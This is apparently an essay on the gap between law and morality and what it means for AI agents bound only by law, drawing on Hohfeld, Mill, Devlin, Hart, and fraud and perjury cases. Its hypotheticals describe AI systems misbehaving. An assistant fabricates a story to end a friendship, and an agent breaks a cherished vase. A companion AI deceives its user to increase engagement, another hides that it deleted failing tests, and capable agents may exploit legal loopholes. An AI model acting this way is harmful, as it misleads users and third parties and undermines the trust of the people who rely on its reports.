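# Lawful but harmful conduct: the gap between legal permission and morality, and what it means for AI that is bound only by law

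## What it means for harmful conduct to be lawful

Lawful but harmful conduct is conduct that injures or mistreats someone without breaking any legal rule. It includes most lies, most failures to help a person in trouble, and a good deal of manipulation, exploitation, cruelty and betrayal. Philosophers of law have long argued over how much of this conduct the law should prohibit. The question now has practical importance because companies sell AI agents, which carry out tasks on someone's behalf, such as sending messages, buying things and negotiating. Some legal scholars want the law to be the main limit on what these agents will do for the people they serve. How much wrongdoing that limit would allow depends on how much is legal.

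Suppose a man resents his flatmate Priya's friendship with Tom and asks an AI assistant for a message that will make her drop him. The assistant writes a message that falsely claims Tom said at a party last month that he had outgrown Priya and kept seeing her out of habit. Priya believes it and stops answering Tom's calls.

The man wronged both Priya and Tom, but in a typical US state neither could do much about it in court. Defamation covers false statements that damage a reputation, and saying that someone has grown tired of a friend is unlikely to do that. Civil fraud generally requires a financial loss. Intentional infliction of emotional distress requires outrageous conduct and severe distress, and one nasty story would rarely qualify. The legal rules against interfering in relationships mostly protect contracts and business dealings, not friendships.

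Four bodies of law could have forbidden the message. Criminal law lets the state prosecute and punish. Tort law lets a victim sue over a civil wrong, such as negligence or defamation, usually for money. Contract law lets people enforce the promises they have exchanged. Regulation lets public agencies write and apply rules for particular activities, such as selling securities or advertising medicines. A *lawful wrong* is conduct that wrongs someone but breaks no criminal, civil or regulatory rule of the jurisdiction in question. Whether an insult can be a lawful wrong depends on the jurisdiction, because Germany punishes insult as a crime while US law permits most insults.

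### Four senses of "lawful"

People call an act lawful in at least four different situations, and only two of them fit that definition.

The plainest is the act that no rule forbids. The story about Tom is one.

In other cases, a rule forbids the harmful act but the victim can get no remedy. *Law-Following AI* (2025), a law review article by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, gives the example of a prisoner who needs a daily dose of medicine for a month to avoid permanent damage to his eyesight. The warden wants to make an example of him and forges a note from the prison doctor, so the pharmacy withholds the drug. The Eighth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids this, and the prisoner can sue a human warden for damages under a federal civil rights statute. If the warden were an AI system, he could not, because the statute allows suits only against a "person". The medical staff would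 not be liable either, because they were deceived, and *Law-Following AI* assumes that the state itself has immunity. The prisoner would have nobody to sue, even though the same constitutional rule still applied.

The law actively protects a third kind of act. The First Amendment stops US legislatures from banning a great deal of speech, including hurtful speech, so Congress cannot prohibit a columnist's cruel opinion of a senator. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on building law into AI systems, notes that free speech protections may also block some legal restrictions on AI systems.

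Finally, people loosely call an act lawful when a rule forbids it but nobody enforces the rule. Driving slightly over the speed limit is the usual example. Kolt and colleagues point out that lawmakers wrote most laws expecting only partial enforcement. A self-driving car that never exceeded the limit could disrupt practices that the public and lawmakers tacitly accept, such as speeding in a medical emergency.

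Lawful wrongs include both acts that no law forbids and acts that the law protects. The AI warden and the speeding driver both break a rule, whatever happens to them afterwards, so the law gives an agent that takes it seriously a reason to refrain in their cases, but not in Priya's.

### Liberties, claim-rights and wrongs

When someone defends an unkind act with "I have a right to do it", the word "right" can mean quite different things. The American jurist Wesley Hohfeld sorted them out in an article of 1913, and lawyers still use his scheme. Two of his definitions do most of the work:

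- Priya has a *claim-right* against her flatmate that he not do something exactly when he owes her a duty not to do it.
- The flatmate has a *liberty* (Hohfeld's own word was "privilege") to do something to Priya exactly when he owes her no duty not to do it.

In an example Hohfeld discussed, the owners of a shrimp salad tell a guest that he may eat it if he can, but they do not promise to stay out of his way. The guest now has a liberty to eat the salad, but no claim that anybody pass it to him or even leave it on the table.

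The flatmate, like the guest, has a *bare liberty* to send the message, meaning only that he has no legal duty not to send it. No legislature has approved of what he did, and nobody owes him help in doing it. The columnist also has what Hohfeld called an *immunity*, because Congress lacks the power to impose a duty on her to keep her opinion to herself. But that immunity holds against the government. It does not oblige a newspaper to print the column or a private company to build an assistant that will draft it. So the fact that a request is legal, in either sense, does not by itself entitle the person making it to an AI system's help.

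The same vocabulary works for morality. Priya has a moral claim that her flatmate not deceive her to cut her off from a friend, and he has a matching moral duty. The law imposes no such duty on him. A lawful wrong combines the victim's moral claim with the wrongdoer's legal liberty.

Harm is something else again. To *harm* a person is to set back their interests, whether or not anyone acted wrongly. To *wrong* a person is to violate a claim they have. The two often go together, and in Priya's case they do, since she loses a friend through a deception. But they can come apart in both directions. A baker who opens a better shop across the street harms the old baker, perhaps ruins him, and wrongs nobody. If Priya had seen through the story at once, her flatmate would have wronged her all the same, with little or no harm done. This matters for judging AI agents, because an agent that finds its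 principal a cheaper supplier also harms the old one. Nobody should count that as a failure of the agent's ethics. (The *principal* is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts.)

### Law as a limit on AI agents

A *law-bound agent* is an AI system limited only by the law in what it does for its principal. It is a limiting case, useful for seeing what the law does and does not do by itself. The legal scholars who write about AI agents do not recommend it.

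*Law-Following AI*, by O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes AI agents that are loyal to their principals but refuse illegal actions, even when the principal orders them or stands to gain. A worse alternative is what the article calls "AI henchmen", agents that are also loyal but treat the law only as a source of trouble to avoid. A henchman may obey most laws most of the time, but it breaks the law when doing so is advantageous. The article compares it to a drug smuggler who carefully keeps to the speed limit because being pulled over would be far worse than losing a few minutes.

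The proposal is narrower than its name suggests. It mainly concerns foundational laws (central criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law) rather than every law, and it would let an agent run some legal risk. The article argues that the case is strongest where AI agents exercise government power. It also argues that when loyalty to the principal is not enough, research should focus on law before developers' own values, chiefly on grounds of democratic legitimacy. But it expressly does not claim that law should be the only further constraint, or that agents should do no moral reasoning of their own, so it would be a mistake to cite it as a defence of an agent bound only by law.

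An AI system is not a legal person, but Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, argues that it is already subject to law in a practical sense, because its conduct either complies with the law or violates it. The usual working assumption is therefore to apply the rules as if a human had acted in the same way. Kolt gives the example of a founder who hands a start-up's work to a team of agents. One scrapes websites, perhaps against their terms of service, and another produces glowing forecasts for investors that may amount to fraudulent misrepresentation.

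The assumption matters a great deal when a prohibition depends on a state of mind. Fraud, for example, requires a knowing falsehood. If courts held that software cannot know anything, an agent could lie people out of their savings without committing fraud, and many other wrongs would be lawful for it too. *Law-Following AI* proposes several solutions. Courts could infer knowledge or intent from the agent's instructions or its recorded reasoning, or they could drop the mental element for AI agents. An agent would then comply with a ban on deceptive business practices only if it never made false or misleading statements to get someone's property. This rule would be stricter than the one humans face, but it would apply only where property was at stake, so it would not help Priya.

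Kolt and colleagues work on what they call *legal alignment*, which means designing AI systems to operate in accordance with legal rules, principles and methods. Compliance with legal rules is one of its three parts. The other two are using lawyers' methods of interpretation to read vague instructions, and borrowing legal structures such as the fiduciary duty, a duty to put another person's interests ahead of one's own in a given matter. They call legal alignment a lower bound for safe and ethical AI, "necessary, but not sufficient", because law often does not address important moral questions and encodes only a small part of a community's values. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which sets out a legal architecture for AI agents, takes the same position and draws on the philosopher Onora O'Neill's point that enacting a principle as law does not show that it is a matter of justice or virtue.

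"Necessary" is a little too strong, even by the survey's own account. Kolt and colleagues also write that a robustly aligned system would not comply with laws supporting genocide or slavery, and that some lawbreaking, such as certain acts of civil disobedience, can be morally desirable. For victims like Priya, though, the larger issue is how much harmful conduct the law permits.

### What a purely legal test lets through

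Running a legal test step by step shows that room most clearly. O'Keefe sketched one in *Law-Following AI 1*, an April 2022 blog post that preceded the article. In it, an agent is considering an action X that would benefit its human principal, H.

1. If X is clearly illegal, the agent does not do it.
2. If X may be illegal, the agent gives all the relevant information, without slanting it, to a "Counselor", which could be a human lawyer or an automated system. The Counselor estimates the legal consequences. The agent weighs these against the benefit to H and decides.
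3. Otherwise, the agent does X.

The Counselor has to imagine an idealised dispute in which everyone knows all the relevant facts, so the agent cannot make an act acceptable by hiding the evidence. An act that would go unpunished in practice still counts as illegal, so the agent cannot use the henchman's usual excuse that no one will be punished. Rules that are unenforced or have no remedy also still apply.

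Now let X be the story about Tom, which is not clearly illegal. A cautious agent might consult the Counselor anyway, and the Counselor would report that Priya and Tom would almost certainly lose in court even if all the facts were known. The expected legal cost is close to nothing and H badly wants the message, so the agent writes it either way.

A law-bound agent counts other people's interests only where a legal rule protects them. The post gives the example of an agent carrying a box, which steers around a vase because breaking it would violate the owner's rights. Suppose instead that H owns the vase and does not care about it, but his elderly mother, who lives in the house, loves it and has no legal claim to it. If the straight path is two seconds quicker, a law-bound agent takes it and breaks the vase, because it gives her distress no weight. Such an agent can be worse than a selfish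 person who stays within the law, since most selfish people would still walk around the vase.

In Hohfeld's terms, a legal liberty to send the message normally comes with a liberty not to send it, and a decent person would choose not to. The last step, "Otherwise, do X", removes that choice. If nothing else constrains the agent, it will do anything the law doesn't forbid whenever its principal would benefit.

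None of this refutes the post, which offers a rough sketch and does not claim that obeying the law can replace the ordinary aim of getting an agent to do what its principal intends. If H is kind and would be appalled by the lie, an agent faithful to his intentions never proposes it, so the procedure has no lie to filter out. But that protection depends entirely on H's character, and the flatmate in the example has asked for the lie.

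Capable agents may also find more lawful ways to do wrong than people do. *Law-Following AI* notes in its research agenda that such agents will have strong incentives to look for legal routes to their goals, including gaps that lawmakers would close if they knew about them, and could use those gaps before anyone closes them. Kolt and colleagues raise the related worry that a system could follow the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. They suggest training systems to accept the law as a standard for their conduct and to interpret it in light of its aims. That could help with loopholes, but it seems unlikely to help Priya, because legislatures have reasons not to outlaw things like lying to one's flatmate about a friend.

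### The agent's own acts, its help, and the people affected

In the example so far, the assistant drafts the message and the flatmate sends it. If he had given the assistant access to his account, it could have sent the message itself and answered Priya's questions with more made-up details. The moral difference between doing a wrong and helping with one is debatable, but helping is usually easier to justify legally. Liability for assisting generally requires that the person being helped committed a legal wrong, so helping with a lawful act is normally lawful too. Some help with *illegal* acts may also be lawful. *Law-Following AI* leaves open whether the First Amendment would allow a rule against AI agents giving advice on how to break the law.

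How much the law already protects a victim also depends on who the victim is, and sometimes it is the user. Suppose a companion app's operator wants people to spend more time on it, and its AI character tells Priya the same lie about Tom so that she will be lonelier in the evenings. The agent is then acting for the company against the person it is talking to. Priya has a contract with the company, and consumer law protects her, including through the federal ban on unfair or deceptive commercial practices, so the lie may well stop being lawful when a business tells it.

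A *counterparty* is someone on the other side of a deal. For example, the seller of a painting may not know what it is worth, and the buyer's agent may not tell them. Contract and fraud law give sellers some protection, but less against silence than against lies.

A *third party* is someone affected by the agent's conduct who is neither its principal nor a party to any dealing with it. Tom is one, and so is Priya when the flatmate is behind the message. Third parties have not agreed to any terms of service and can seldom rely on consumer law, so they depend on general criminal and tort law. They may never learn that an AI system was involved. The fiduciary duty that some researchers want to build into AI assistants would not obviously help them, because it would make the assistant more loyal to its user, who in Priya's case is the flatmate who wants her to lose her friend.

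## Why legal systems leave some wrongs alone

A legislature could make it an offence to break up a friendship with a lie, or at least let Priya sue. Whether it should is part of the old question of how much of morality the law should enforce.

Thomas Aquinas asked in his thirteenth-century *Summa Theologiae* whether human law should repress every vice. He thought it should not, because laws are written for a whole population and most people are far from perfect. The law should forbid the graver vices, which most people can avoid, and above all those that injure others and would make society impossible if permitted, such as murder and theft. He thought stricter rules would lead people who could not keep them to do something worse. Aquinas applied the same reasoning to prices. In his view, a seller who charges more than a thing is worth does wrong, but without deceit, human law treats the sale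 as lawful unless the price is wildly excessive. He added that leaving the sale unpunished does not mean approving of it, the same idea that Hohfeld's bare liberty expressed more than six centuries later.

This does not explain Priya's case very well, because almost anyone can avoid inventing a story about Tom. Later writers looked for a principle to determine which conduct the law should govern.

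### Mill's harm principle

The best-known principle is the *harm principle* of the English philosopher John Stuart Mill, set out in *On Liberty* (1859). It holds that society may use power against a person's will only to prevent harm to others. The person's own good is not a sufficient reason to force him, and neither is other people's opinion that he is acting wrongly, though they may argue with him or beg him to stop. Mill meant this to restrain public opinion as well as legal penalties, and he limited it to adults in what he considered civilised societies.

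*On Liberty* gives the example of a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, an official may seize him, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, the official may warn him but must let him decide.

Mill argued from utility, meaning people's long-term interests, rather than from natural rights. He claimed that people gain more by letting each other live as they see fit than by forcing everyone to live as the rest think best. He also distrusted such force because he thought the rules societies enforce mostly reflect the likes and dislikes of their more powerful members.

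Mill's harm principle is hard to apply because hardly anything a person does affects only that person. *Law and morality* (Simmonds, 1998) describes the worry that behaviour that harms nobody today may gradually lower moral standards and so harm people in the long run. If such remote effects count as harm, the principle rules out almost no legal prohibition. Mill needed a reason to ignore them if they don't count, and he never defined harm. *Law, limits of* (Smith, 1998) reports that dissatisfaction on this point led some liberals to stop balancing harms and rely on individual rights instead.

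Mill's utilitarianism creates a further difficulty, since a utilitarian should presumably break the rule whenever that would make people happier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Limits of Law* gives the usual answer, that governments do better over time by sticking to the rule than by calculating case by case. That may well be true, but it seems a weak basis for a rule with no exceptions.

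### Wolfenden, Devlin and Hart

Mill's principle became a practical political question in Britain in the 1950s. An 1885 statute had made homosexual acts between men illegal, and by 1954 more than a thousand men a year were being imprisoned for them, according to the UK Parliament's account of the *Wolfenden Report*. The government appointed a committee under John Wolfenden, which recommended in September 1957 that homosexual acts between consenting adults in private should no longer be a crime, because some private morality and immorality is "not the law's business".

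History & Policy's *Wolfenden and beyond* traces the Wolfenden committee's premises to Mill and his predecessor Jeremy Bentham. The committee held that criminal law exists to preserve public order and decency, to protect people from what is offensive or injurious, and to guard the vulnerable against exploitation and corruption. It thought individual freedom should prevail beyond that. Parliament enacted the recommendation for England and Wales in 1967, according to the Human Dignity Trust's page on the *Wolfenden Report*.

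The judge Patrick Devlin, in his lecture *The Enforcement of Morals* (1959), objected that the Wolfenden committee had not kept to its own principle. It left prostitution legal but wanted to keep punishing men who lived on prostitutes' earnings, even though it found that these arrangements were mostly voluntary and suited both sides. Its reason was that such men exploit human weakness. Devlin replied that all sexual immorality does so, and that an exception this wide would let the law into every area of morality. The objection is fair, and anyone who wants the law to stop exploitation but leave immorality alone still has to say how the two differ.

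Devlin's own argument runs in three steps:

1. Shared ideas, including ideas about right and wrong, hold a society together.
2. If its members stop agreeing on these ideas, the society disintegrates.
3. A society may use the law to protect whatever is essential to its existence.

Devlin concluded that a society may legislate against immorality just as it may against treason, with no theoretical limit. A man who gets drunk at home every night may harm nobody else, but Devlin asked what sort of society it would be if a quarter or half of the population did the same. He thought lawmakers should judge what is immoral by what twelve jurors drawn at random would agree on after discussion. He also pointed out that the victim's consent is no defence to murder or assault, which he thought made sense only if those crimes are offences against society as well as the victim.

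*Legal moralism* is the view that the immorality of conduct is itself a reason to prohibit it by law. Devlin is its most famous defender, but he wanted lawmakers to prohibit conduct on this ground sparingly. He thought they should tolerate as much individual freedom as they can without endangering society, respect privacy where possible, and be slow to act on new moral questions, because moral indignation may fade within a generation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he came to support Wolfenden's main recommendation, although many accounts of the debate describe him as opposing it.

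In *Law, Liberty and Morality* (1963), the Oxford legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart started from the premise that legal coercion always needs a justification because it makes people suffer, both those it punishes and those who give up what they want for fear of punishment. A society's moral beliefs (its *positive morality*) are not enough to justify coercion, because people can criticise those beliefs using more general principles (*critical morality*). If a society were devoted to persecuting a minority, for example, it would arguably be better for that society to disintegrate. Hart also argued that the rule against consenting to one's own killing or injury could be explained as paternalism, which protects people from themselves, rather than as the enforcement of morals.

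Hart's most damaging objection was to the second step of Devlin's argument. Hart accepted that no society could survive without some shared rules about violence, honesty, promises and property. But Devlin needed the much stronger claim that abandoning any part of a society's morality threatens its existence, and he offered no evidence for it. Perhaps he meant that a society simply is its morality at a given moment. Any change in moral opinion would then destroy one society and create another, but nobody thinks this happened to England when changing opinion led it to decriminalize private sex between men in 1967.

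Hart's position also has a weakness. Once he allowed paternalism, he needed an idea of harm that covered consenting victims and tortured animals but left out moral corruption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds that he used the word in several ways without showing how they fit together. But he seems to have been right to reject Devlin's disintegration argument.

### Harm, wrongness, or both

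The American philosopher Joel Feinberg tried to repair Mill's principle in *The Moral Limits of the Criminal Law* (four volumes, 1984–1990). In his version, a setback to someone's interests counts as harm only if it results from another person's wrongful act or omission. A baker who loses his business to a better baker is not harmed in this narrow sense. Feinberg held that preventing wrongful harm to others is always a good reason for a criminal law, provided that the law would work and no equally effective measure would be less burdensome. He added an *offense principle*, under which preventing serious offence to other people is also a good reason, and he thought there were no other good reasons.

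Including wrongness in the definition of harm resolves the baker case, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a further question. If wrongful harms matter because they are wrongful, why should wrongs that cause no harm never count? One of Feinberg's examples is a bloody gladiatorial contest between volunteers in front of a consenting audience. Many people feel there is a reason to ban it, but the harm principle doesn't provide one.

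Contemporary legal moralists therefore start from wrongness. Michael Moore means conduct that is actually wrong, whereas Devlin meant conduct that a jury would condemn. Moore argues that lawmakers have some reason to criminalize any wrongful conduct, including breach of contract and treachery among friends. But other reasons, such as liberty, privacy and the side effects of enforcement, usually outweigh it. On his view, then, there is some reason to punish Priya's flatmate, but there are stronger reasons not to.

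Antony Duff would limit criminal law further. He thinks that only *public* wrongs, those that properly concern the whole political community, give any reason for criminal punishment. Domestic violence tests this view. Criminal law was long reluctant to enter the home, as the legal scholar Jeannie Suk has described, and this let men abuse women there. Duff can answer that violence is a public wrong wherever it happens. But someone then has to decide which wrongs concern the public, and that is most of what the theory was meant to settle. Moore avoids this problem but says little about where the line should fall, because that depends on how much each of the competing reasons weighs.

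### Why harm does not explain the gap

The Hart-Devlin debate was mostly about conduct that harms no one, or only people who have agreed to it. Most lawful wrongs harm people who have not agreed. Priya lost a friend through a deception, which is a harm even in Feinberg's narrow sense, so the harm principle would allow a law against what her flatmate did. In an example from Kleinig's *Ethics and Criminal Justice*, a man promises to marry a woman, changes his mind on the wedding day and leaves her at the church without a word. He has wronged her and made her suffer, but what he did would not usually be a crime.

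The harm principle limits when society may interfere, but Mill was explicit that this does not mean society should interfere whenever it may. In his view, a harmful act creates a case for punishment that good reasons can defeat. People may behave better when left to their own judgement, or trying to control them may do more damage than it prevents. Moralists, on the other side of the debate, reach much the same conclusion, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the two camps probably share most of their reasons for restraint. Those reasons explain why the flatmate's lie is legal better than a choice between Mill and Devlin does.

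Any explanation of why the law leaves some wrongs alone has to cover civil law as well as criminal law, since Priya cannot sue her flatmate either. Philosophers tend to focus on criminal punishment, and some of their arguments apply only to it. Joseph Raz, for instance, defended a version of the harm principle partly on the ground that criminal penalties invade a person's autonomy indiscriminately. That is true of prison but less true of lighter sentences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the footballer Jermaine Pennant, who played top-division matches with an electronic tag under his sock. An order to pay Priya a few hundred dollars would restrict her flatmate even less.

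### What enforcement would cost

Some wrongs are too hard to prove. For example, a woman might tell her boyfriend that she loves him so that she has somewhere to live until her new job starts. To hold her liable, a court would have to establish what she felt several months earlier, and she may not be sure herself. Hart made a similar point about consent, which people sometimes give under pressure too subtle to prove in court.

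Courts would also punish innocent people if these wrongs were illegal. Suppose a manager presents a junior colleague's idea to the board as his own. This is normally legal in the United States, where copyright does not protect ideas. But people often reach the same idea independently or forget where they first heard it, and to an outsider they look just like someone who stole it. A court could protect them by demanding very strong evidence, but then most of the thieves would go free too.

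Legal systems also leave some wrongs alone because enforcement is expensive. If a friend promises to help you move house and goes to the beach instead, a day in court would cost far more than the broken promise did. English and US courts do not generally enforce a promise given for nothing in return, and Kleinig cites an old legal maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles. Enforcement can also cause harm. Moore argues that banning prostitution restricts the supply to people willing to break the law, which raises profits and attracts organised crime. Devlin said something similar about illegal abortion, which was dangerous largely because only unskilled people would perform it.

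A rule against bad conduct can also discourage good conduct that resembles it. A man who knows nothing about a firm carelessly tells his cousin to take a job there, and the job is a disaster. If relatives could sue over careless advice, careful relatives would stop giving advice too. Aquinas, following Augustine, warned that a law aimed at removing every evil would also remove many good things.

Enforcing a law against adultery would invade privacy, because investigators would have to find out who had slept with whom. Devlin thought adultery that breaks up marriages did as much damage to society as bigamy, but he would have left it legal because a ban would be too difficult to enforce. When the US Supreme Court heard the case of a man whom police had arrested in his bedroom for sex with another man, his lawyer, Laurence Tribe, said the question was what the state of Georgia was doing in that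 bedroom. Even justified laws can intrude deeply on a relationship. Suk found that some protection orders against domestic abusers amounted to a divorce imposed by the state, sometimes against the woman's wishes.

Officials can abuse the power to enforce vague rules. Being rude to strangers is wrong and often hurtful, but an offence of rudeness would let police officers decide whose rudeness counted, and they would probably enforce it mostly against people they already disliked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says the prospect of unfair enforcement can be a decisive reason against a criminal law, and cites the unequal impact of existing criminal law on different racial groups. A legislature can still accept some of this risk, as Germany's does by making insult a crime.

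Other reasons to leave some wrongs alone would remain even if enforcement were cheap and accurate. A son who never phones his lonely mother treats her badly. If he phoned every Sunday to avoid a fine, she would hear his voice but couldn't learn from the call whether he cared. According to Moore, one reason against any coercion is that it makes freely chosen good conduct less likely. This argument is persuasive where the victim wants affection or respect, but it is a much weaker reason to leave deception alone, because a flatmate who told the truth for fear of a fine would have served Priya perfectly well.

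Finally, lawmakers can leave some wrongs to conscience and reputation. A regular at a US restaurant who never tips breaks no law, but the staff remember him and his friends notice. Mill wrote that where the law cannot sensibly act, a person's own conscience "should step into the vacant judgment seat" and judge all the more strictly because nobody else will. Reputation works only when others find out, so the flatmate's reputation does not suffer as long as Priya believes him. Whether anything comparable to conscience or reputation could restrain an AI agent is a separate question.

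These reasons do not apply equally to every lawful wrong. Proof would be fairly easy in Priya's case, since the message is on her phone and Tom can deny what it says. The objection to a law is that such quarrels are very common, the loss in each is hard to value, and hearing them would mean questioning a roomful of friends about who said what at a party. Legislators could limit the law to flagrant cases with an open-ended standard such as "unconscionable", but courts would then have to decide which lies between friends were bad enough.

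### Duties, ideals and the right to do wrong

In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller distinguished a *morality of duty*, the basic rules that make social life possible, from a *morality of aspiration*, which concerns living as well as a human being can. Borrowing a comparison from Adam Smith, he likened duties to the rules of grammar and aspirations to a critic's advice on writing beautifully. Law can enforce rules as definite as those of grammar, but no court can order a person to be generous or brave, because there is no definite standard for those virtues.

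Devlin had similarly said that the law is concerned with the minimum. He quoted a 1942 judgment by African elders in what was then Northern Rhodesia. They told a man in a family dispute that they had the power to make him divide the crops, but "not power to make you behave like an upright man".

This explanation accounts for many mean but lawful acts, such as the son's neglect of his mother, but not for the flatmate's lie about Tom. The rule against lying to people to cut them off from their friends is very definite, and the flatmate broke a duty by ignoring it. Devlin's own illustration has the same flaw. He contrasted the Ten Commandments with the higher ideals of the Sermon on the Mount, but the commandments forbid adultery and coveting, which English law does not punish.

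In "A Right to Do Wrong" (1981), Jeremy Waldron went further than arguments from cost or vagueness and argued that people sometimes have a moral right to do what is morally wrong. One of his examples is a lottery winner who spends everything on racehorses and champagne and gives nothing to a desperately deserving charity. In Hohfeld's terms, the winner may have a moral duty to give and also a claim that others not force him to. These are consistent because the claim restricts what other people may do to him, not what he ought to do himself. Waldron argued that such rights protect choices in the areas of life that matter most to who a person is, such as politics, friendship and the use of one's own money. If rights covered only morally acceptable choices, he argued, they would protect mostly trivial ones.

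Renée Jorgensen Bolinger replied in "Revisiting the Right to Do Wrong" (2017) that some permissible acts are morally better than others, and that people can shape their lives and characters by choosing among them. The choice between a career in medicine and one in music, for example, is important even though neither option is wrong. She explained the feeling that outsiders should leave the lottery winner alone by the principle that wrongly interfering is a more serious mistake than wrongly holding back. If she is right, people owe the winner restraint because they might interfere wrongly, not because the winner has any right to be selfish. This is similar to the ordinary worry about wrongful convictions.

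Even if Waldron is right, his argument would be hard to apply to the flatmate. He defends people's choices about the important parts of their own lives, and the lie took away Priya's choice about whom to keep as a friend.

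## Lies that are neither fraud nor perjury

A lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false but presents as true. The flatmate's story about Tom is a lie, but he could have misled Priya without lying. Suppose Tom left a party ten minutes after Priya arrived because he had a train to catch. If the flatmate writes only that Tom left ten minutes after she arrived, his statement is true, but Priya may still conclude that Tom is avoiding her. Many people think misleading someone with true words is less bad than lying, though Priya could lose her friend either way.

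US law has no general rule against lying or misleading. It forbids them in particular settings. The best-known prohibitions are against fraud, which mostly concerns money and property, and perjury, which concerns statements under oath.

### The elements of civil fraud

State law governs most private lawsuits for fraud, and the requirements differ slightly between states. *11.3 Fraud*, a guide to Virginia law, lists six elements, all of which the victim must prove: a false representation, of a material fact, made knowingly, with intent to mislead, on which the victim reasonably relied, and which caused damage.

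Fraud requires a false statement. Suppose a dealer sells a painting as an original although he is sure it is a copy, and it turns out to be an original. He lied, but the buyer has no fraud claim because what he said was true. *Intentional Misrepresentation or Fraud* (2024), a Massachusetts jury instruction, does, however, count a misleading half-truth as a false statement.

The statement must also be about a material fact, meaning roughly one that would matter to a reasonable person's decision. Suppose a man selling his car says he is moving to Denver, when really he is bored with the car. If the buyer doesn't care why he is selling, the lie is immaterial. A café owner who calls his coffee the best in Chicago, though he thinks it is mediocre, is stating an opinion. *Fraud and Misrepresentation*, a legal reference work, explains that such "sales talk" and "puffing" are generally not fraud.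 Courts usually treat false statements about what the law is as opinion too, unless the speaker claims special knowledge or is the listener's fiduciary. An AI system that presents itself as a legal expert might therefore have less legal freedom to lie about the law than a neighbour.

A liar by definition believes that what he says is false, so no lie falls outside fraud and perjury for lack of knowledge. The knowledge requirement protects people who make honest mistakes. A few lies lack an intent to mislead. A student whom everyone saw cheating may deny it to the dean, without expecting anyone to believe him, because he thinks the dean won't punish him without a confession.

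Reliance is missing when the victim doesn't act on the lie. If a seller falsely says the roof is new, but the buyer ignores him and relies entirely on her own inspector's report, she cannot sue for fraud over the roof.

A fraud claim requires damage, which excludes most of the lies that people tell each other in private life. A man falsely tells his neighbour that his father is dying so that she will look after his dog for the weekend. She misses her sister's birthday but loses no money. He knowingly lied about an important fact and she relied on it, but she would normally have no claim for fraud.

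### Deception without financial loss

Federal criminal law is stricter about lies told to get money. The defendants in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Kousisis et al. v. United States* (2025) were Stamatios Kousisis and the painting company he helped manage, which had won work on a bridge and a railway station in Philadelphia. Pennsylvania's transport department required contractors to give part of the work to a disadvantaged business, which federal rules define as a small firm owned and run by socially and economically disadvantaged people. Kousisis said the company would buy about $6.4 million of painting supplies from one such firm, but that firm only passed along invoices and cheques and kept a fee. The painting was satisfactory, and the painting company made a gross profit of more than $20 million.

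The defendants argued that they had not committed fraud because the state got what it paid for. The Court upheld their convictions for wire fraud, which is a scheme to obtain money or property by false pretences using electronic communications. The statute does not mention loss, and the Court found that older law had not always required it either. In an 1840 case from Maine, a man traded away a horse by claiming it was a well-known one called "the Charley". He insisted that it was just as good, but the court upheld his conviction. The private lawsuit for deceit does require financial loss, because it exists to compensate the victim, but a victim who has lost nothing can still often cancel the contract.

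Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but worried about how far the reasoning would go. He imagined a babysitter who, embarrassed by an old burglary conviction, tells a couple over the phone that she has no criminal record. She does an excellent job and they pay her well. Gorsuch thought it absurd to treat her as a federal criminal, and he would have required proof that the victims did not get what they were promised. The majority replied that the materiality requirement keeps the statute from covering everyday lies.

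That reply is incomplete, because the majority did not decide what "material" means in wire fraud. If a lie is material whenever a reasonable person would attach importance to it, the babysitter seems to be guilty, since most parents would care about a burglary. The government proposed a stricter test, that a lie is material only if it goes to the essence of the bargain. Justice Clarence Thomas doubted that even Kousisis's lie would meet that test, because the contracts were for repairing bridges. So the decision leaves it unclear whether the babysitter has committed a crime that carries up to 20 years in prison.

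*Kousisis* matters most for AI agents in their dealings with counterparties. An agent that wins a contract with an important lie may be taking part in a federal crime even if its principal then delivers everything the customer paid for. But obtaining money or property must be an aim of the scheme. The U.S. Supreme Court has said explicitly that wire fraud does not cover schemes aimed at interests unconnected with property, so a lie that harms only a friendship is still outside the statute.

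### Perjury and the literal truth

Under the main federal perjury statute, a witness commits perjury by wilfully saying something material under oath that she does not believe to be true. A witness who lies to a reporter on the courthouse steps does not commit perjury, because she is not under oath. A witness who understates her age by five years while testifying about a car crash probably does not either, because her age is unlikely to be material to the case.

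*Bronston v. United States* (1973) concerned a witness who misled his questioner without saying anything false. Samuel Bronston owned a film production company that had dozens of foreign bank accounts. At a bankruptcy hearing, a creditor's lawyer asked whether he had any Swiss bank accounts, and he truthfully said no. The lawyer then asked whether he ever had. Bronston answered that the company had held an account in Zurich for about six months. He did not mention his personal account in Geneva, which he had used for nearly five years and from which he had drawn more than $180,000 in cheques.

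A jury convicted Bronston, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction. Chief Justice Burger accepted that the answer implied Bronston had never had a personal account, and that Bronston may well have meant to mislead. But the statute covers only what a witness states, not what the statement implies. Burger also thought the lawyer should have noticed that Bronston had not answered the question, and asked it again. If jurors could convict a witness for what they guessed he was trying to suggest, honest witnesses who gave confused answers would be at risk too.

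The decision does not protect every clever answer. The trial judge had told the jury about a person who enters a store 50 times in a day and, when asked how many times, says five. Burger doubted that this answer was even technically true, because whether an answer is true depends on the question. He also noted that fraud law goes further than perjury law in punishing false impressions made from true statements, because a swindler chooses which facts to present, while in court the lawyers mostly control which facts a witness presents.

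A conversation with an AI assistant is more like the swindler's case in this respect. Suppose a user asks whether her code works, and the assistant replies that all the tests passed without mentioning that it deleted the failing ones. She could ask a follow-up question, but unlike Bronston's answer, this one gives her no hint that she should.

In 2025, the Supreme Court applied a similar distinction to lies about bank loans. *Court rules for former Chicago alderman on "false statement" charges* (Howe, 2025) describes the case of Patrick Daley Thompson, who took out three loans totalling $219,000 from a bank that later failed. When he received an invoice for about $269,000, including interest, he told the debt collectors that he had borrowed $110,000, the amount of the first loan. A jury convicted him under a federal law against false statements made to influence the Federal Deposit Insurance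 Corporation, which insures bank deposits, and he served four months in prison.

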